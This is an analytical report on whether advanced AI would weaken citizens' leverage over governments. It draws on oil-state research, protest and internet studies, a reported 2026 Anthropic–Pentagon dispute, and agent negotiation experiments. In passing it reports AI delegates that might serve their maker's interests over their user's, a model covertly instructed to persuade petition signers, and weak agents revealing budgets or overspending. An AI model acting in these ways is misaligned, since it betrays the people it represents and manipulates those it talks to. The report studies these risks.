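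He explains the welfare state in the same way. Industrialisation uprooted so many people that socialist revolution became a serious threat, and governments in the advanced economies introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public healthcare to avert it. A government that did not fear revolution would lack that reason to provide them.

Two other mechanisms could make things worse. Governments competing with foreign rivals might regulate AI companies more lightly, and those companies could then take over much of the energy and logistics industries and gradually merge with the security state. The power to stop an economy would also move from workers to these companies, which could withhold AI from an entire country. Carvalho compares this to a national strike.

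People might also become less capable. If AI will soon do a job, people have little reason to spend years learning it, and the next generation has fewer skilled people to learn from. In the bargaining model, this lowers citizens' fallback while AI raises the government's. With a total of 100 and a government fallback of 70, citizens whose fallback fell from 10 to 4 would receive 17 instead of 20.

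Carvalho's argument about industrial concentration depends on advanced AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. His other two mechanisms could still operate if open models were cheap. But they require robots as well as software, since a state that has automated its clerks may still need people to repair roads and guard prisons. He also assumes that elites care little about everyone else. Even selfish owners of companies that sell to the public would have a reason to keep customers solvent, because consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. But each company would still save money by replacing its own staff, even if all companies lost customers as a result.

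People may not use their leverage while they have it, either. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center report in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected it to have a major effect on their own job.

### What oil did to governments

Nobody can test these arguments directly, because no government has had AI that could replace its people. For revenue, the closest comparison is a government funded by oil. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives largely on income from a resource, usually paid by foreigners, and so has less need to tax its own people.

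In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and region. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to reduce demands for representation, and oil money also paid for repression.

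But oil-rich countries might differ from others in ways that would make them autocratic even without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some results even suggested that they became less so.

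Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and prices soared. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after that change. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) studied oil discoveries, which depend partly on geology, and estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years.

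The case that oil has done some harm to democracy since the 1970s is fairly good, but a country can find oil and remain democratic. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and its policies since then also matter. It puts the state's oil income into a fund invested abroad, aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, and still taxes its people heavily. Most of its budget comes from ordinary economic activity, so a Norwegian government that lost its taxpayers' cooperation would be in serious trouble despite the fund.

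In one respect, the comparison with oil probably understates what AI could do. Oil revenue can pay soldiers but cannot replace them, and Gulf monarchies that hardly tax their citizens still give them government jobs and subsidies to keep them loyal. A ruler with automated police could save that money. The comparison may also exaggerate the danger, because oil lies under a state's territory, whereas private companies own most advanced AI, often in another country. A government that depends on taxing those companies will have to keep them content. Andersen and Ross's turning point suggests that it matters who collects the money. If the profits from an AI boom went straight to the treasury, the boom would resemble the oil industry after nationalisation.

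### Do people watch tax money more closely?

One proposed link between oil and bad government is that people care less about how officials spend money that didn't come from their taxes. Researchers can test this with experiments, which avoid many of the problems of comparing countries.

Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that expected an oil windfall. A public-awareness campaign led randomly chosen participants to think of the district's revenue either as a windfall or as taxes, and gave some of them details of how the district spent it. Those led to think of the revenue as taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and act against the incumbent. Better information about spending reduced the difference, apparently because people cared about misused windfalls once they knew of them.

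Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues reached a different result in *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (2019). They varied whether participants heard that government money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and found that the source made no meaningful difference to participants' willingness to hold leaders to account. Their later article *Owning It* (2022), with Lucy Martin, puts more weight on whether people think of the money as theirs.

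Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied the effects of actually collecting a tax, rather than only telling people about it. The government of Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, ran a property-tax campaign in neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. Compliance rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work.

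These experiments suggest that asking people to pay taxes makes them more demanding of their government, but that they can be almost as demanding about other public money if they know about it and consider it their own. A government funded by AI companies could therefore keep its voters alert by publishing what it receives and spends. But none of the experiments measured how governments respond to these demands. Ugandans may watch oil money as carefully as tax money, but a government that doesn't need their taxes can more easily ignore what they find.

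### Paying citizens directly

Alaska tried to make residents feel that the state's oil money belonged to them. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of that money, and since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident an annual dividend from the fund, often between $1,000 and $2,000.

Alaskans have defended the payment. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 per cent of voters opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Yet in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The next year, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that legislators must approve each dividend like any other spending, so residents had no automatic right to the amount set by the formula. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature has mostly paid less.

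Alaska's dividend gives residents a strong shared interest in how the state manages its fund, which helps them at elections. But it gives them little security in a dispute with the government, because a majority of legislators can reduce it. A dividend from AI profits would have the same weakness unless a constitution or an independent trust protected it. Alaska is also one state in a large democracy and doesn't control the federal courts or the army, so its dividend is little evidence of how a national autocracy would treat a promised dividend.

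### Facial recognition and protest in China

The evidence on AI and coercion is more direct. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

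It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because officials bought the most where they expected it. The economists therefore looked at weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which officials cannot control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI, weather that usually favoured protest produced less unrest than elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, as the economists acknowledge, and it depends on reports of unrest that censorship may distort.

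The purchases also helped the companies. A firm that won a contract for facial recognition produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on repression thus helped fund better AI, which the government could then buy.

The study concerns an established autocracy and fairly simple AI. Facial recognition helps police identify a protester, but people still have to make the arrest, so the results are better evidence about the cost of controlling a population than about whether a government could do without one. The control is also incomplete. In November 2022, protests against covid restrictions broke out in several closely monitored Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the economic damage from the restrictions was another reason to drop them. More capable AI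 could monitor many more people for the same money. Whether a democracy would use it that way depends on its laws and on whether the people and companies it relies on agree to help.

### A supplier refuses

In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused some of the U.S. government's terms for using its Claude models. The Pentagon had used the models since 2024 and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

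In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company objected to two broad uses of its AI, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons in the future, but considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. Anthropic also maintained that it had no objections beyond these two and that operational decisions belong to the military.

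The government argued that elected leaders and the military, not a contractor, should decide how to use lawful tools. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Defence Department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in either disputed use. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quotes Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal.

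So both sides could say they opposed mass surveillance while disagreeing about what the term covers. If buying location records in bulk and analysing them with AI is lawful, a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. The government can fairly reply that in a democracy Congress should close that gap, because voters can remove legislators but not Amodei.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The formal designations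 in March relied on two laws, which led to separate court cases.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
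| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process. The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the earlier refusals, and warns that the ruling could expose other contractors who disagree with the government.

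Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that contractors may still use Claude for unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

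### What the refusal could achieve

A supplier's leverage over a government depends on how easily the government can replace it. Fortune reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic could withhold its own AI model but could not stop the government from buying another. As in Mohseni's model, competition left the supplier with little leverage.

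Replacing Claude was still difficult for the Pentagon, which allowed itself six months to do it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, its chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Other agencies kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, says that the military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

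The restrictions were only contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut down a model it had delivered. The Pentagon could perhaps have ignored the terms in secret, but it spent months trying to change them. That is modest evidence that law and habit still constrain officials, even when nobody outside is watching. The injunction that blocked Hegseth's order for contractors to end all business with Anthropic is also modest evidence of this.

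Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Governments and AI companies still need skilled staff, who can put pressure on them by objecting or resigning. That pressure will also weaken if AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

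None of this gave ordinary citizens a say. They benefited only insofar as a company chose to defend an interest they shared, and it could have chosen not to. The appeals court's reasoning also affects proposals to train AI to refuse unlawful or oppressive orders. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even though the company had no access to the delivered model, and that this could count as a security risk. Under that reading, a government could exclude a model from its defence contracts because of refusals its developer built in to protect citizens.

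## Whether technology in citizens' hands has restrained governments

Citizens with their own advanced AI would not have to rely on a company like Anthropic to defend them. People have long hoped that citizens could use technologies such as the printing press, the mobile phone and the internet to restrain governments. Optimists expect better-informed and better-connected citizens to force governments to change what they do, while pessimists expect governments to adapt and perhaps gain more from the technology than their citizens do.

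For a tool to restrain a government, people must use it for politics, learn something from it and act together on what they learn. The government must then give way instead of ignoring or punishing them. Researchers have good evidence on how phones and the internet changed people's beliefs and actions, but much less on how governments responded.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

The broadest study concerns 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch video on their phones. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with records of 3G coverage from 2008 to 2017. Coverage reached different regions of a country in different years, so they could compare changes in opinion between regions with and without it. They also used differences in how often lightning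 struck each region, because frequent strikes make mobile networks more expensive to run and so tended to delay 3G for reasons unrelated to politics. Both methods found effects in the same direction.

Over the decade, 3G reached another 39 per cent of the people in an average region. Confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points as a result, from an average of 51 per cent, and the share of people who thought the government corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent. If the effect is proportional, bringing 3G to a whole population that had none would lower confidence by about 6 points.

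Confidence in government fell only where the government left the internet uncensored, even though 3G brought more people online in censored countries too. The fall was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. This suggests that people were learning about their governments and not just getting angrier online. Guriev and colleagues also found that corruption scandals changed opinion more in regions with 3G, and that confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

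Voters acted on their new opinions. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, 3G coverage in an average region grew from 37 to 90 per cent of the population. This growth reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points and turnout by 2 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists in government also lost votes.

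A government that loses votes when people discover its corruption has a reason to be less corrupt, but Guriev and colleagues measured opinions and votes, not whether corruption fell. They also could not test how much of the effect came from false stories. They describe both YouTube videos that exposed corruption by Russia's former prime minister Dmitry Medvedev and false stories that spread through WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 election campaign in Brazil.

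### Phones and protest in Africa

Where elections can't remove a government, people may have to protest. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) studied older 2G phones, which offered calls, texts and very little internet, across Africa between 1998 and 2012. It compared phone coverage in small areas with news reports of protests, and introduced the lightning method that Guriev and colleagues later used.

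Phones led to more protest only in bad economic times. *Liberation Technology*, the economists' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on how the economists counted protests. A recession gives people a grievance, and people without work lose less by spending a day protesting. About half of the effect came from better information. The other half came from coordination, because people with phones responded more to their neighbours' decisions to join in. The effect was especially strong in cities, under nondemocratic governments and where the state controlled the traditional media.

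Guriev and colleagues found that 2G was, if anything, associated with slightly higher approval of governments. This is compatible with 2G helping people protest, since a determined minority can organise a protest, while a survey mostly reflects the views of everyone else. A basic phone was enough for people who already wanted to protest, but discontent apparently spread to the wider public only with mobile internet.

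More protests do not necessarily bring more concessions, and the study did not count concessions. Manacorda and Tesei also consider why governments let the networks spread at all. They suggest that the economic gains from phones could outweigh the political drawbacks for governments. Citizens' access to phones was therefore partly protected by rulers' desire for the economic activity that depended on them. If AI lets a government do without its citizens' businesses, it will lose less by cutting off their tools.

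### Free access that few students used

China blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when people can get round the blocks. They randomly divided 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups, though *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts the number at roughly 1,400. Some students received 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship. For four months, the researchers also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about the sites and then with quizzes that offered small cash prizes.

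Access alone did very little. Chen and Yang found that nearly half the students never used the tool, and according to SCCEI, fewer than 5 per cent of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. Encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, more than two-fifths of the 12.9 minutes that the newspaper's American subscribers spend on its website. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that fear probably wasn't what had held them back.

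Reading it changed the students' views. They knew more about events the government had censored, expected slower economic growth and reported 21 per cent less trust in the government. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. In Clark, Golder and Golder's terms, the students prepared to exit without using their voice. Their leaving would put pressure on the government only if it needed them to stay.

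The news also did not spread far among students. When a student knew about a sensitive event from foreign websites, her roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question on it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the whole student population. In this model, censorship remained effective even when many more students had free access, because too few of them looked for sensitive news or passed it on. Nearly all students became informed when everyone received both access and encouragement, but Chen and Yang assumed that the government would not respond.

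Chen and Yang note that the Chinese government could shut off some of the cheaper tools, and did so temporarily during sensitive periods such as the annual meeting of the National People's Congress. It tolerated them for most of the year, presumably because many businesses needed them to reach the global internet. Only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought such tools at the time, so the government lost little by tolerating them.

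### What a government learns from an open network

The networks people use to organise also let the authorities see who is organising. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied this in the Syrian civil war, where the government controlled internet access and could vary it by area. She argues that the government used open connections to gather intelligence on particular opponents. When it cut access, the opposition found it harder to organise, but the government also knew less about whom to target, so its violence became more indiscriminate.

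To test this, Gohdes had to separate killings aimed at particular people from indiscriminate ones. She sorted some records by hand and trained a program on them to classify more than 65,000 killings, according to Hossein Dabbagh's review of her book *Repression in the Digital Age* (2025). In Gohdes's preliminary figures (2014), about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

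These figures measure the kind of violence, not the amount, so they don't mean that the internet caused more deaths. The Syrian government also chose when and where to cut access, often alongside its offensives. Dabbagh points out that a shutdown might make violence easier or might be a reaction to tension that was already rising.

During the fuel-price protests of 2019, Iran's government adapted in another way, by cutting off the global internet. Protesters had to rely on state-controlled messaging apps that lacked end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. Dabbagh adds that elites and state institutions kept their own internet access, so the government could disconnect its critics with much less disruption to itself.

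### When a tool changes the balance

In these studies, a new technology matters most where a government controls the old media but does not yet control the new one. Mobile phones in Africa and 3G networks in Europe, Asia and Africa spread under such conditions, and the study of students in Beijing created them artificially. These conditions may be temporary, so a study of the years when officials were still learning to control a technology can overstate what it will do for citizens later.

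The effect also depends on whether people want information and can organise to act on it. The Beijing students could read almost anything, but most did not look, and those who did had no movement or opposition party to join. Africans with phones could act on a grievance they already had, together with neighbours who shared it. European voters could punish a government by voting for another party, without organising anything themselves.

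Finally, citizens have some protection when the government would lose something by cutting them off. It may need the network for trade or for spying on its opponents, and a blackout may anger people who had not been protesting. Citizens would probably not choose a protection that depends on the government spying through the network.

A tool can therefore increase protest and still leave people worse off. Suppose only the government has gained AI, so its fallback is 70, the citizens' fallback is 10, and citizens receive 20 of the 100 points that cooperation produces. A tool that helps citizens organise strikes might lower the government's fallback to 60 and raise the citizens' share to 25. But if the police can use the same tool to find the organisers, the threat of arrest might also lower the citizens' fallback to −5, which would reduce their share to 17.5. Counting protests or surveying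 trust would not show whether the citizens' share had risen or fallen.

### Hall's plan for political superintelligence

The political economist Andy Hall thinks AI could do more for citizens than earlier tools did. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who credited cheap printing with making modern democracy possible. Printing made information cheap, and Hall argues that AI also makes it easy to find, analyse and understand. He acknowledges that societies took roughly two centuries of upheaval to absorb the printing press, and that AI is more centralised. A company can alter a hosted model remotely overnight, which was never possible with a printed book.

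He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand their situation, contest power and act. He divides the work into three layers.

For the first, information, Hall relies on research by Snyder and Strömberg on American newspapers. In his account, more intensive coverage led voters to know more about candidates and vote less along party lines, and it produced legislators who worked harder and were more popular. This is the most encouraging evidence for the optimists, because the politicians themselves changed. But it is evidence about newspapers, which employ people to find things out. A chatbot can explain a council's budget to every resident, but it may not be able to tell them where missing money went if no reporter has investigated.

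Hall's research shows how much a model's political advice depends on its sources. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to plenty of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. He proposes better tests of how models handle politics, and new ways to pay news organisations for access to their work.

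The second layer is representation. Most people don't have time to watch what their representatives do, which leaves politicians free to please donors or do very little. Hall wants each citizen to have an AI delegate that watches constantly. It could follow school board meetings and flag decisions that affect her, comment on proposed regulations, apply for benefits she never got round to claiming, and suggest how to vote.

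This would address the weakness that Chen and Yang found, since a delegate would bring news to people who never look for it. But today's agents are not ready to do this. Hall found that small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI's voting recommendation, and that agents given repetitive, grinding work shifted towards the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. Like Kapoor and colleagues, he also worries that delegates might act in the interests of the companies whose models they run on. He wants to try them first where failure would do little harm, and to add technical checks that would reveal when a delegate acts against its user's interests.

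Even an AI agent that loyally represents a citizen could weaken some of the pressure that citizens now exert on government. A legislator who receives 5,000 letters knows that 5,000 people cared enough to write. If agents can write them without any effort from citizens, the letters are weak evidence that people care, and she may reasonably ignore them. People also learn to work together by running campaigns and attending meetings, and they may need that ability when a petition fails.

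Hall's third layer concerns who governs the AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published principles for their models, but each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can change them at any time. Hall suggests something like a constitutional convention, where companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding limits. A company reluctant to move first could promise to accept outside review, including a power to halt its work, once its competitors accepted it too.

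He admits this is the most speculative part. When he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing. His proposals also deal mainly with the power of companies. A citizen in a dispute with her own government would need the same rules to also stop officials from changing her delegate's behaviour, and governments would take part in writing those rules.

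### What people have done with AI so far

Evidence about AI itself is newer and covers fewer of the steps by which a tool might restrain a government. The largest part of this evidence concerns what people ask AI for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations with ChatGPT and other models from 2023 to 2025. Zu used two AI models to classify the users' messages and checked the method against human judgments. About 3.9 per cent of the conversations (168,000) were political in a broad sense that includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency.

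Most of these users wanted practical help, and they asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they gave opinions. After the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to AI became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, though Americans did not turn to AI for politics much more often. Zu found no similar change among users elsewhere.

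The practical requests are a hopeful sign, because nobody had to pay these people to ask. A man whose housing benefit has stopped already has a reason to seek help, whereas a student in Beijing had to be persuaded that foreign news was worth reading. AI may therefore reach even people with little interest in politics through their everyday dealings with the state. But the users in Zu's data don't represent citizens in general, because they had agreed to publish their conversations, shared them by choice or used a public site for comparing models. Zu also cannot tell whether anyone sent the complaint or whether the agency answered it, because the data end with the conversation.

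*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied whether people learn about policy from chatbots, using 397 conversations about issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment. Participants answered the same questions about their knowledge and confidence before and after talking freely with a chatbot. The paper concludes that people's engagement and their sense that they could understand politics mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. That fits the Beijing experiment, in which giving students information achieved little until they took an interest. However, comparing the same people before and after a conversation can't show whether a good newspaper article would have taught them as much.

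*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 paper, reports two randomised studies of real British petitions. Participants were more likely to sign after talking with a model secretly instructed to persuade them than after discussing a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Signing a petition is a small political act, whereas Chen and Yang saw no increase in protest after 18 months.

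The participants in the petition studies did not direct the AI. Someone else chose the cause and hid the purpose from them. A tenants' association could use such a system to fill a public meeting, but a ministry could also use it to collect signatures against the tenants. The studies are therefore evidence that AI can mobilise people, but not that it gives them more power over their government.

None of these three papers followed a benefits appeal to its decision or measured what an official did differently. The claim that AI in citizens' hands will restrain governments still rests largely on inference from newspapers, phones and the internet. But phones connect people to one another, and coordination accounted for about half of phones' effect on protest in Africa, while a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. A thousand tenants could each ask an AI about the same illegal rent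 increase and get excellent advice without discovering one another, unless someone built the tool to bring them together with their consent.

A trial could test the claim more directly. Researchers could choose towns at random, offer an AI agent to residents whose benefit claims the local office had refused, and compare those towns with others. If the residents won more appeals, the agent would have helped them individually. It would have restrained the office only if the office also began to refuse fewer valid claims from people without an agent. The researchers would have to follow the towns for several years, because the government might respond to many successful appeals by correcting its decisions or by abolishing the right to appeal.

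## Whether a personal agent can hold its own, and for whom it works

If every benefit claimant had an AI agent, the benefits office would soon want AI too. How much claimants gained would then depend on how well their agents did against a stronger opponent, and on whether those agents acted in the claimants' interests.

### Kulveit's argument

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that ordinary people could still lose power even if everyone had an AI representative that served them faithfully.

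Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that people have 60 per cent of the world's capacity to pursue goals, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. Giving AI only to people would raise their share, but he thinks it would be strange to expect people to have AIs loyal to them while the US government and the companies that build AI have none.

A government might guarantee every citizen a basic AI representative, but anyone who spent more on computing power would get a better one. Large organisations already hire better lawyers than most people can afford, and Kulveit expects AI to widen the gap. At present, companies rely on human thinking, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. With AI, a citizen's cheap model would have to compete with a company's most expensive one.

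Organisations may also gain more from AI than individuals do. They spread their thinking across many employees, who lose information and delay decisions as they pass work along. AI could prevent much of this loss and delay. Individuals have less of this problem to fix, because each person's thinking already happens in one brain.

Even if companies and states had only the same model as everyone else, they could run many copies that share information and follow one plan. Citizens' agents would be harder to coordinate because they would serve people with different aims.

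Kulveit still prefers this to a world in which only companies and states have good representation. He concludes that personal agents help at the margin, but people also need "something like a state" that aims to empower its citizens. He doesn't explain how people who were losing leverage would get or keep such a state.

He is also unsure about a central step in his argument, that the weaker agent will lose. He expects it to, but says this "is not clear" because nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect the deals agents reach. His research group tried to study the question experimentally but had to stop almost all of the work for lack of money.

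### What a good negotiator is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. In an online exchange, *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, he suggests that loyal AI representatives would mostly solve the problem if they helped people use the power they now have. A critic in the same exchange asks what such a representative could do for a labourer who has been outclassed by robots and has nothing left to bargain with.

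The bargaining model suggests that Greenblatt is right while governments need their people, and that his critic is right once they don't. So far the model has split the gains from cooperation evenly. Suppose instead that the side with the better agent gets 60 per cent of what is left after each side receives the value of its fallback. Before AI, 80 points are left, so citizens receive 58 in total with the better agent and 42 with the worse one. Once the government's fallback has risen to 70, only 20 points are left, and citizens receive 22 or 18. Having the better agent therefore gains citizens 16 points before AI but only 4 after the government's fallback has risen. By then, an agent would help its user more by finding her another source of income than by negotiating well.

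### Experiments with unequal agents

Researchers have since run some of the experiments that Kulveit wanted. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the two could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

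Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weak agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing they tested had completed. The strong model was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. Users with a weak buying agent paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than with the strong one. Users with a weak selling agent received about 7 to 14 per cent less. Their profit would have fallen by a larger percentage, because they still had to cover the wholesale cost.

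The weakest models also made mistakes that a sensible person would avoid. One of the small Qwen models exceeded its user's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases. Some buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

A trial with real people and goods found a larger disadvantage for buyers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had Claude models trade their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement. In the market whose deals people carried out, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

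Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across the four runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12 or 13 per cent of that, whether buying or selling. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

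The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so tougher instructions probably wouldn't make up for a weak model. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and other people might have been harder to please. But a benefit claimant might be even less likely to notice a bad result, because she can't see what a better agent would have won.

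### Where a good-enough agent is good enough

Buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment may have lost little because the retail price limited what a seller could reasonably ask. Second-hand goods have no such price, which may be why a weak agent cost buyers more in Anthropic's trial. Rules set a similar limit in many dealings with a state. In a benefits appeal, for instance, a better agent adds little if a cheap one can find the right rule. Officials have much more discretion in a tax settlement or a plea bargain, so a person with a weaker agent would probably lose more.

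*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated markets, supports this argument within limits. Up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an AI agent. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with live music, and an order counted as a success only if it met every requirement. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, two commercial models came close to the best possible result for customers. An open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market.

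The open models did noticeably worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Some commercial models also did worse when they had more options. Claude Sonnet 4's results fell by 65 per cent when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. A cheap agent may therefore do nearly as well as an expensive one only if someone has already narrowed down the options. A government could do this by publishing a complete list of benefits, with the conditions for each in a form that any agent can read.

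A better model would not solve every problem. All the models that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave businesses that responded quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. An agency could exploit this bias by instantly offering a low settlement.

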